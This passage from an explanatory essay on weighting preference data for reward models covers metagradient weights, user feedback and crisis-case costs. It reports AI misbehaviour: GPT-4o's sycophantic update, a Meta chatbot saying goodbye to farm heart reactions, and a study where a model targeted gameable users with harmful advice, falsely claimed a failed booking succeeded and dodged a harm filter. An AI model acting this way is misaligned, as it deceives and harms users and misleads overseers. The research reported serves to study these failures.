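If training on comparison $i$ moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the target loss, the derivative is negative and the comparison should get more weight. The calculation is much longer over many steps, because changing one update alters every later one.

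The resulting weights can look nothing like density ratios. In the earlier example, importance weights of 0.5 for chat and 3 for coding lowered the length-only reward model's prediction for the longer answer from 62% to the correct 46%. A metagradient would instead raise the weight of every comparison in which the shorter answer won, in both chat and coding, because each one lowers the prediction. The prediction reaches 46% once these comparisons count about 1.9 times as much as the others. This produces the same reward model as the correct importance weights, but the learned weights contain no estimate of how much coding there will be.

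This freedom lets learned weights respond to shifts in judgement and to bad labels, but they can also remove the influence of a legitimate minority whose judgements are missing from the target sample. If the reward model accounts for prompt type, and so needs no weights, any further fall in loss on the target sample would come mostly from fitting chance features of that sample.

Differentiating through a whole training run is computationally demanding, so Driss and colleagues usually divide the run into 10 or 20 segments. They train for one segment, calculate how each of its weights affected the target loss, adjust those weights, and go on to the next segment. At the end of the run, they reset the model to its original parameters and start again with the improved weights, typically five to ten times or more.

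When Driss and colleagues differentiated through only one training step at a time, the method worked much less well. A plausible reason is that looking one step ahead doesn't account for what later training would have achieved anyway. Early in training, training on a comparison that favors working code lowers the target loss, but it adds little if thousands of later comparisons teach the same thing. Driss and colleagues suggest that short horizons may partly explain why earlier attempts at learned weighting failed.

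Longer horizons are also relevant to the concern that importance weights lose their effect in large networks. The metagradient reflects the actual optimiser and length of training, so the search favours weights that still have an effect when training stops. Those weights may lose their effect if a developer later trains for much longer.

### What the Arena experiments found

Driss and colleagues used 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people put their own prompts to two models and vote for the better answer. Their main target was STEM, meaning science, mathematics and coding. The 13,592 STEM comparisons came from other datasets and were judged either by annotators with relevant expertise or by checking whether a mathematical solution was correct. They used half of these to guide the weights and half as the test set. The reward model was a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion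 parameters.

Without weights, the test loss on STEM was 0.663. Always predicting 50% gives 0.693, so the reward model had learned very little about these comparisons from Arena votes. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, which raised the reward model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the preferred response from about 52% to 57%.

Some of this gain may come from better labels, so the fall from 0.663 to 0.557 does not isolate the benefit of matching the deployment mix. The STEM target differs from the Arena data in its prompts and in how carefully people judged the responses, and the learned weights can be higher for careful judgements as well as for scientific topics. Other experiments confirm that the weights respond to label quality. When Driss and colleagues added 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the weights of those comparisons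 gradually fell during the search, and performance recovered in almost all cases. They also had Gemini 3 Flash relabel the Arena data, and it agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of these synthetic labels to 45,000 human ones improved on the human labels alone only when they learned the weights.

Learned weights also did better than three attribution methods for discarding data. These methods estimate how much each training example contributes to performance on the target, so that a developer can keep only the highest-scoring examples. The table gives each method's test loss on STEM.

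| Method | Keeping 10% of comparisons | Keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 |

In the same comparison, learned weights reached 0.578 with all the data. They also had the lowest loss on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033.

Every attribution method did far worse than guessing when it kept only a tenth of the comparisons. Driss and colleagues suspect that response length is the reason. The preferred response was the shorter one in 81% of the comparisons that TracIn kept, against 40% in the full data, so a reward model could learn to favour brevity. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because influence functions had a slightly higher loss than TracIn even though the preferred response was shorter in only 57% of the comparisons they kept.

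### Overfitting, cost and transfer

When each training comparison has its own free weight, the search can fit the target sample too closely. This happened with Expert, a target set of sophisticated Arena prompts, where 3,000 comparisons guided the weights and 547 were used for testing. With the full 155,577 training comparisons, the first few adjustments to the weights lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it.

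Driss and colleagues guard against this by stopping when the loss on a separate set of 100 comparisons is lowest. That set is small for this purpose. If individual losses have a standard deviation of about 0.4, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.04, as large as the difference between learned weights and TRAK. Comparing two versions of a model on the same 100 examples cancels some of this noise, but a developer with a larger target sample should reserve more of it for deciding when to stop.

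The method also takes substantial compute. Even with a very small reward model, it took 58 GPU-hours on 77,000 comparisons to reach a lower test loss than every alternative that used less compute.

Learning a rule that assigns weights can reduce the computing resources required. Driss and colleagues turned the prompt and both responses into embeddings containing 4,608 numbers in total. They fitted a formula that multiplies each number by a coefficient, sums the products, adds a constant, and converts the total into a non-negative weight. The rule has 4,609 parameters however many comparisons there are, and it performed about as well as separate weights for each comparison. It also works on comparisons that arrive later. A rule learned from a pool with 45,000 Arena comparisons still helped when they applied it to all 155,577.

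Both the rule and the individual weights carried over to larger models. Driss and colleagues learned them with the half-billion-parameter model, then trained reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one epoch without adjusting the weights. Weighting lowered the STEM loss at every size. But the training data in these runs included 5,000 STEM comparisons, so part of what transferred may have been a rule for recognising them.

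### Train on the target sample or use it to set weights?

A developer who has judged comparisons from the target distribution could add them to the training data. Driss and colleagues tested this with 33,000 Arena comparisons and budgets ranging from a quarter of their 6,796 STEM comparisons to all of them. They put the whole budget into training, used all of it to guide the weights, or used 250 comparisons to guide the weights and trained on the rest. Splitting the budget gave the lowest test loss at every budget size.

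The paper presents this as a win for weighting over fine-tuning, but the winning arrangement trains on most of the target comparisons, including 6,546 of them at the largest budget. The result is better evidence that a few hundred comparisons are enough to guide the choice of weights. It doesn't show how complicated the weights need to be. STEM comparisons make up only about 17% of the unweighted mix at the largest budget, and the search may have helped mainly by increasing their share. Giving every STEM comparison the same larger weight would be an easy way to test this.

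Some theory supports the advantage over fine-tuning. Driss and colleagues analysed a linear model with more parameters than examples, in which an exhaustive search picks the subset of the feedback that works best on the target sample. They proved that selection can help even if every label is correct and only the inputs have shifted. In their example, one of two important features hardly varies in deployment, so errors in its coefficient add almost nothing to the deployment error. The right subset concentrates the model's error in that coefficient, and the deployment error goes to zero as the feedback grows. Training on all the feedback and then fine-tuning leaves an error that never disappears. If both features vary equally in deployment, selection loses its advantage. The theorems on fading weights do not rule out a benefit from selection, because the search discards examples.

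### Choosing data instead of weighting it

Researchers have far more experience using a target sample to choose data for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The method most similar to importance weighting is Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR), which Sang Michael Xie, Shibani Santurkar, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang introduced in 2023 for pretraining data. DSIR counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in each document, grouping these into a fixed number of buckets to keep the calculation fast. For each bucket, it estimates the frequency in the target text and divides it by the estimated frequency in the raw text. It multiplies these ratios across all the words and pairs in a document to get the document's weight. It then draws documents at random, favoring those with higher weights.

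A product over hundreds of words becomes extreme for the same reason a product over hundreds of tokens does. But DSIR draws without replacement, so a document with an enormous weight enters the training set only once, which works like a cap on the weights. When Xie and colleagues trained general language models with Wikipedia and books as the target, DSIR beat random selection by about 2% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. For preference data, word counts would easily separate coding from chat, but if different people use the same words, the counts wouldn't show a change in who is asking.

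Random selection has been a hard baseline to beat. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. The scores are averages over the tasks, and the balanced random baseline draws equally from each source dataset.

| Selection method | Uses a target sample | Chosen from 200,000 | Chosen from 5.8 million |
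|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced | No | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | No | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Medium perplexity | No | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | No | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Embedding similarity (GTR) | Yes | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Embedding similarity (NV-Embed) | Yes | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | Yes | 44.2 | Too expensive |
| Hidden-state similarity (RDS+) | Yes | 46.4 | 50.5 |

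All the methods that score examples without a target sample did worse than random choice. The methods that use a target sample did about as well as random choice or better, and the best, RDS+, did much better. RDS+ compares examples using the internal representations of the model to be trained. Its advantage depended heavily on the task. With the larger pool, it beat the better random baseline by 16.5 points on school mathematics but by only 0.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

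Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They sorted candidate examples into ten groups by similarity to the target sample and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each group. When they measured similarity with gradients, closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the target sample. When they used embeddings or hidden states, the relationship was weak, and in a few cases the most distant group gave the lowest loss. This is a problem for importance weights based on embeddings, because the prompts that most resemble deployment may not be the most useful ones to train on.

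A lower loss did not always mean better performance either. When Nayak and colleagues trained on the closest groups, embeddings beat gradients on four of five tasks despite a much higher loss on the target sample. The STEM experiments measured success mainly by loss, so it is somewhat uncertain how much better a policy trained on the weighted reward model would be.

When Nayak and colleagues selected only a few examples, gradient similarity performed best on average. As the number rose toward 10,000, random selection often matched or beat popular methods. A larger selection has to include less relevant examples, which makes it more like a random one. Consistent with this, Ivison and colleagues found that the selection method RDS+ improved when it chose the same number of examples from a much larger pool. Preference datasets are closer in size to the smaller pool, and developers usually train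 on most of their data, so they should expect modest gains from selection.

Selecting training examples can help even when there is no distribution shift to correct. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports a small improvement over random choice when the training pool and the target sample came from the same dataset. The correct importance weights would then all be one, so the gain must come from choosing more informative or cleaner examples. Some of the gain in experiments with a real shift probably comes from this too.

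### If the future differs from the target sample

Both preference studies tested weighting under favourable conditions. Lodkaew and colleagues assume that the target sample comes from the deployment distribution, and Driss and colleagues split one STEM collection into a target half and a test half. A developer's sample comes from the past and may not match future deployment. The results therefore show only that weighting can help on average when the target sample matches deployment. Rare cases can get worse even when the average loss improves.

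The closest test of an unseen future is an experiment on ranking models. Arena ranks models by how often people prefer their answers, and a reward model can also rank them by its average score for each model's responses. Driss and colleagues learned weights that made the two rankings agree, then tested the reward model on responses from held-out models. Across nine splits, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights chosen to lower the target loss, and 0.95 with weights chosen for ranking. The learned weights remained useful on responses from unfamiliar models, but the prompts and votes still came from Arena.

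Weighting can help even if the target sample doesn't match deployment exactly. In the length-only example, coding made up 20% of the feedback, and the weights raised its share to 60% to match the target sample. If the real share in deployment is 50%, the weighted model has a loss of 0.696, compared with 0.723 for the unweighted one. If the real share is 30%, the weighted model is worse, at 0.709 against 0.684. The two losses are equal at about 40%, halfway between the feedback and the target sample, so weighting helps in this example whenever deployment is closer to the target sample than to the feedback.

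Recent logs will often meet that condition for an established product, especially if the feedback is a year or two old, although noise in the weights makes it somewhat harder to meet. A direct test would take the target sample from one month and the test comparisons from several months later. It should compare the weighted reward model with an unweighted one and with one trained on both the original feedback and the target sample, because a developer could use either alternative without estimating weights.

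## What if people's judgements change, and not only the prompts?

Weights based only on prompts and responses cannot correct a judgement shift. Suppose that for one prompt and one pair of responses, 90% of annotators prefer response A but only 30% of users will. Let $m$ be A's lead in reward. A weight $w$ that depends only on the prompt and the responses multiplies every judgement on this pair by the same number:

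$$\text{weighted loss} = w\,\big[-0.9\log\sigma(m) - 0.1\log(1-\sigma(m))\big]$$

$$\text{lowest where } \sigma(m) = 0.9, \text{ for every } w > 0$$

The reward model therefore learns that A wins 90% of the time, whatever the weight.

Weights that include the judgement can correct this. Each vote for A gets a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and each vote for B gets 0.7/0.1 = 7, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 judgements to 200. But if every annotator had preferred A, there would be no votes for B to reweight. The method works only if some annotators already judged as the users will, as in the culture experiment, where the training data included Indian judgements.

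The developer also has to know the 30% figure, which is what the reward model is supposed to predict. Weighting is worthwhile only if a ratio learned from a few pairs applies to many others, for instance because most votes for B come from an identifiable group of annotators.

### Feedback from users who choose to give it

Chat products already collect judgements from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but most people never press them. The probability that a user gives feedback on a response is called the propensity, $e(x,y)$. Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each rating by $1/e(x,y)$, so that one rating stands in for all the similar responses that nobody rated. Up to a constant, this is the importance weight from rated responses to all responses:

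$$\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x,y \mid \text{rated})} = \frac{P(\text{rated})}{e(x,y)}$$

Suppose half of a chatbot's responses are about coding and half are for companionship. Users are satisfied with 60% of the coding responses and 90% of the companionship responses, or 75% overall. They rate one coding response in 1,000 and nine companionship responses in 1,000. A million responses then produce 500 coding ratings and 4,500 companionship ratings, and 87% of all ratings are positive. Weighting each coding rating by 1,000 and each companionship rating by 111 brings the estimate back to 75%, but reduces the effective sample size from 5,000 to 1,800.

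This correction has three conditions, which *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) sets out for drug safety, where researchers rarely test compounds that look dangerous. The developer must know the propensity or estimate it well. The propensity must not depend on the hidden judgement, given the measured features, and it must never be zero.

The first condition is easier to meet in recommender systems. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that the propensity there is the probability that the platform showed someone an item. The platform's software chooses which items to show, so it can record that probability. Nobody records the probability that a chatbot user will press a button, so a developer has to model it.

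The second condition fails if dissatisfied users rate responses more often than satisfied ones. Suppose satisfied coders rate 0.05% of responses and dissatisfied coders rate 0.175%. The average for coding is still 0.1%, so every coding rating still gets a weight of 1,000, but only 30% of these ratings are positive, although 60% of coders are satisfied. The ratings would look the same if only 30% were satisfied and everyone rated equally often. A developer could not tell these cases apart by collecting more ratings, and would have to ask a random sample of users whether they are satisfied and get most of them to answer.

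The third condition is the overlap condition again. It fails for anyone who never gives feedback, perhaps including people who abandon a conversation in distress.

### When silence is ambiguous

Some signals have no negative version at all. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have disliked it or may simply have had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on such signals. They assume that a copy occurs only when the user both likes the response and is disposed to act. Let $p$ be the estimated probability of the first and $t$ of the second. The probability that someone liked a response they did not copy is then

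$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

With $p = 0.6$, the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy is 13% for factual questions if users copy 90% of the answers they like, and 57% for casual conversation if they copy 10%. The ImplicitRM method uses these probabilities as soft labels. It alternates between estimating them and updating two small networks, one for $p$ and one for $t$.

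Wang and colleagues tested the method on three preference datasets with known labels, hiding most of the labels to imitate optional feedback. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Treatment of silence | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| As dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| As dislike, with inverse propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
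| As a noisy label (SelectMix) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| As a mixture of like and dislike (ImplicitRM) | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Propensity weighting alone achieved almost nothing, because it still counted silent but satisfied users as dissatisfied.

ImplicitRM's advantage may not carry over to real users. Copying reveals only the product $pt$. A copy rate of 6% could equally come from users who like 60% of responses and copy 10% of those, or from users who like 10% and copy 60% of those. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are already correct, so it doesn't resolve this ambiguity. In practice, resolving it depends on the networks' structure and the features they start from, and the main experiments used features from an existing reward model. The method also helped with features from ordinary language models, but always on simulated feedback. In the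 tests that varied how often users acted on responses they liked, the rate was never below 10%.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Real reactions are far rarer. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a "Love" reaction, to a message, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on these reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The reactions cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues treated every message without a heart as a negative example. They raised the share of positive examples to 10% but did not correct for which users react or which messages they react to.

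The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real reaction rate. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

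| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every message, whatever the user had written. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

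A policy can get more hearts by pleasing more people or by making pleased people more likely to react, and a farewell plausibly does the second. Training on raw reactions therefore rewards the policy for changing how likely people are to react, and weights estimated from the old model's traffic would then be out of date. The 28% gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages, which is little evidence of what users thought of the other messages. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward.

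### Is users' approval the right target?

Even complete and honest feedback from every user would be a questionable target, because people can approve of responses that harm them. OpenAI encountered this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a rollback on 28 April that took about 24 hours.

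The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift, but it did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

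The tests before release are more informative about importance weighting. OpenAI had tried the model on a small group of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overrode them because of the users' response. OpenAI therefore had judgements from a sample of the deployment distribution, and they favoured the wrong model. Weighting the feedback to match those judgements more closely would have increased the pressure toward sycophancy.

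One answer is that the ratings measured the wrong kind of approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would probably catch advice that users come to regret, but not false beliefs that they never discover. Long-term satisfaction is also harder to trace back to any single response.

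Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias in the reward can have a large effect. Consider prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. After ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the share that agree is

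$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing response scores 0.1 points more than every correction, and $\beta = 0.05$, the share of agreeing responses rises to 65%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the share rises to 7%. Sycophancy therefore grows most where the starting model is uncertain about the facts. A few agreeing responses with very high rewards can also raise the share even if corrections score higher on average, because a response's weight grows exponentially with its reward.

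Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. This deliberately departs from what raters prefer. It also requires a way to recognise when the user is wrong, which the ratings do not provide.

### Learning to manipulate a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to treat a small group of users badly and everyone else well, which is harder to notice than sycophancy toward everyone. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users and was then trained on their ratings.

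When all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged people to give in to drug use or violence, and agreed with extreme political views. In a booking task, when the tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the therapy conversations "gameable", meaning they would reward a chatbot for endorsing a harmful plan. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the prompt. It encouraged their plans while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on describing the gameable users as gullible.

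Reducing these users' weight would probably only slow this down, because the policy can learn a separate response for each group, as the reward model did with length and prompt type. A developer has to discard the ratings or replace them with better judgements to prevent it.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify harmful conversations, then either removed them from the training data or relabelled them as bad examples. Both methods often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look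 safer than it was. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model, even without safety data.

The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played the users, and some scenarios were artificial. Real users who reward harmful advice may be rarer or harder to recognise. The result doesn't seem specific to one model, since harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), adds non-gameable users to the advice and politics scenarios, which originally had only gameable ones. It concludes that safety training can either lessen or worsen the harm that emerges, depending on how the environment is designed.

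### Labels from weaker models

Expert judgement is an alternative to users' approval, but experts may not be able to assess the work of models more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor. In weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model learns from correct labels and then labels new data for a stronger one. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

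$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

A value of 100% means the weak labels were as good as correct ones, and a negative value means the strong model ended up worse than its supervisor.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data. On ordinary photographs, a strong image classifier recovered about 61% of the gap. When the photographs had corruptions that the supervisor had not trained on, such as blur or noise, the strong model did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 types.

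The results for preferences were less alarming. A half-billion-parameter model learned from helpfulness comparisons, then judged harmlessness comparisons to train a seven-billion-parameter model with DPO. This recovered 21.8% of the gap, against 23.3% when the smaller model had learned from harmlessness comparisons. However, the larger model had three times as much data in the shifted experiment, which could hide some of the harm caused by the shift.

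Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, weights the supervisors instead of the examples. Several weak models, the supervisors, label the same data, and a strong model learns from a weighted average of their labels. Training starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then alternates between updating the strong model's parameters and the supervisors' weights. With three supervisors, RAVEN recovered 58.9% of the gap in the shifted harmlessness experiment, compared with 40.6% for an equal average. In image classification, the most accurate supervisor usually received the largest weight, although the strong model was not given any correct labels. But if all the supervisors make the same mistake, every weighted average repeats it, and the initial training on unanimous examples reinforces it. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random seeds, so shared mistakes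 seem likely.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error comes from weak labels and how much from the shift. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, a model with one or two billion parameters learned from half of the training data and labelled the other half to train an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They then tested the larger model on the other datasets in the same category.

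One Llama reward model trained this way on HelpSteer3 ranked 75.7% of that dataset's test pairs correctly, but only 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where guessing would give 50%. On Anthropic's data, a model trained with HelpSteer3's original labels instead of weak ones reached 61.0%, and a model trained directly on Anthropic's data reached 72.6%. Of the 18.2-point shortfall, 11.6 points therefore came from the change of dataset and 6.6 from the weak labels. Averaged over all the transfers, the shortfall was 6.37 points, with 5.22 from the change of dataset and 1.15 from the weak labels.

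Le and colleagues reduced the second part to 0.23 points by penalising differences between the reward model's internal representations and those of the pretrained model. The first part remained, because it arises even with the original labels. In one case, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic's data, slightly below the 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor's 59.4%.

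These numbers suggest that a mismatch between datasets can matter more than label quality, but we can't tell from them how much of the mismatch weighting could correct, because the datasets differ in prompts, responses and judges at once. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic's, and UltraFeedback's judgements come from GPT-4 instead of people. Weights based on prompts and responses could correct for the differences in length where the datasets overlap, but not for a difference in what the judges valued. Separating these two effects would require both sets of judges to label the same comparisons.

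## Does weighting by frequency hide rare, high-stakes cases?

It does if the loss counts every error equally. Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference comparisons, of which 10,000 concern people in crisis. The developer collected so many because a bad answer to someone who is suicidal can do irreversible harm. Crises make up 10% of the feedback but only 0.1% of deployment, so each crisis comparison gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. Together the 10,000 crisis comparisons count as 100, against 99,900 for the other 90,000.

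The effective sample size does not reveal this. It is still about 90,000, because the ordinary comparisons all have a weight of 1.11 and make up nearly all of both sums in the formula. Weights near zero add no noise, even when the examples they remove are important.

Reward models are usually trained for a single epoch. In that epoch, a weight of 0.01 cuts each crisis comparison's contribution to the loss to a hundredth of its normal size, so the reward model may learn little from it. Weights tend to lose their effect after long training, and a flexible network might then fit the crisis comparisons despite their low weight.

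### Crisis messages in ChatGPT

A share of 0.1% is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent only) | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

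The categories overlap, so together they cover at most 0.09% of messages. But at 2.5 billion messages a day (the figure in UNU's article on ChatGPT), even 0.05% is about 1.25 million messages.

Weights based on these estimates would be unreliable. Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among users as among messages, so the weight depends on whether the developer counts users or messages. Detection errors matter even more. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the messages that show such signs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If the true share is 0.01%, the classifier flags 0.109% of messages, and 92% of those flags are false alarms. A weight based on the flagged share would be 11 times too large. OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

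### Putting the stakes into the loss

A defender of importance weighting can reply that the weights did exactly what they should. They estimate the average loss in deployment, and the developer chose a loss in which an error about suicide counts the same as an error about a recipe. The remedy is to multiply each loss by $c(z)$, the cost of an error on that example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dep}}[c(z)\,\ell(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fb}}[w(z)\,c(z)\,\ell(z)]$$

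*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) explains why multiplying by cost works, following a 2003 paper by Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe. The explanation uses a distribution $\tilde p(z)$ proportional to $c(z)\,p_{\text{dep}}(z)$, where $c(z)$ is the cost of an error on case $z$. The model with the fewest errors under $\tilde p$ also has the lowest expected cost in deployment. Multiplying by cost is therefore importance weighting toward an imaginary deployment in which costly cases are more common.

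If a crisis error is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, each crisis comparison gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The 10,000 crisis comparisons then have a combined weight of 100,000, half of the total.

The reply is correct, but it depends on how much worse a crisis error is than an ordinary one, which nobody knows. If it is 100 times as bad, crises get 9% of the total weight, and if it is 10,000 times as bad, they get 91%. People who agree that a crisis error is far worse could defend either figure.

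Leaving the feedback unweighted also implies a value for $c$. Crisis and ordinary comparisons have equal weights when $0.01c = 1.11$, so $c = 111$. By collecting so many crisis comparisons, the developer had in effect judged a crisis error to be about 111 times as bad as an ordinary one. Weighting by frequency alone resets this ratio to one, perhaps unintentionally.

### Where the costs could come from

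Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, note that some fields have real prices. When a bank misses a fraudulent transaction, for instance, the cost is the amount of the transaction. Content moderation has no such record, so they suggest using annotators' votes. If $n_{\text{yes}}$ annotators call a comment toxic and $n_{\text{no}}$ do not, the cost of misclassifying it is

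$$c = \left|\log\frac{n_{\text{yes}}+1}{n_{\text{no}}+1}\right|$$

A wrong label carries a penalty of 2.4 when the annotators voted 10 to 0 and 0.34 when they voted 6 to 4. On a large set of online comments, a simple classifier got 5.3% of the labels wrong but incurred 1.8% of the possible penalty, because most of its errors were on comments that divided the annotators.

These costs measure how clear-cut a case is, not how much harm an error does. Ten annotators who agree about a spelling question produce the same cost as ten who agree about a suicidal user. Votes may even understate the harm of errors in a crisis. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and every disagreement would lower the cost. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that consensus may not reflect importance.

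The alternative is to choose the weights by hand. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for robots with a formula that gives a collision about 50 times the weight of a normal example. Fixing the number before the experiments, as that study did, at least prevents a developer from adjusting it to make the results look better.

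Weighting the training loss by cost may not improve a model, even when the costs are reasonable. Kang and Mussmann tried it on four real datasets. The cost-weighted error fell from 4.2% to 3.6% for photographs of injured turkeys, rose from 10.4% to 11.1% for photographs of wild and cultivated plants, and barely changed for the other two. None of the other methods they tried helped consistently. But their costs varied much less than a thousandfold, and most of their models were simple classifiers on fixed features, so the result is weak evidence about crises. They suspect that cost weights help when a model can predict the cost from the input, and a model can at least partly do that for a conversation with someone in distress.

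### How weighted validation hides the damage

Frequency weights also make it hard to detect worse performance on rare cases when the developer uses them to test the model. Suppose crises make up 0.1% of deployment cases, and a change in training raises the error rate on them from 5% to 50%. The average error in deployment rises by only 0.001 × 45 = 0.045 percentage points. If the overall error rate is about 20%, a test on 10,000 cases has a standard error of 0.4 points, about nine times the size of the change. Reducing the standard error to half the change would take about three million test cases.

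The problem would be obvious without the weights. A test set of 10,000 comparisons with the same mix as the feedback contains 1,000 crises, and the errors on them rise from 50 to 500. After weighting, the 450 extra errors count as 4.5, out of a weighted total of about 2,000 errors.

A developer who uses the weighted average to choose between models would therefore prefer a model that is 0.1 points better on ordinary prompts to one with a crisis error rate 45 points lower. Weighting each error by its harm would prevent this mistake. If a crisis error counts as 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, a rise in the crisis error rate from 5% to 50% takes the average harm from 0.25 to 0.70. Reporting the crisis error rate separately is simpler because it doesn't require any estimates of harm, and 100 crisis cases are enough to tell 5% from 50%.

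Because such conversations are so rare, OpenAI supplements its measurements of real traffic with separate tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, chosen because they were likely to elicit bad responses. For severe mental health symptoms, the share of responses that fell short of its guidelines dropped from 73% to 8% with a GPT-5 update in October 2025. That is a fall of 89%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 65% for real traffic. Difficult cases make a change easy to see, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

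### When crisis labels are scarce

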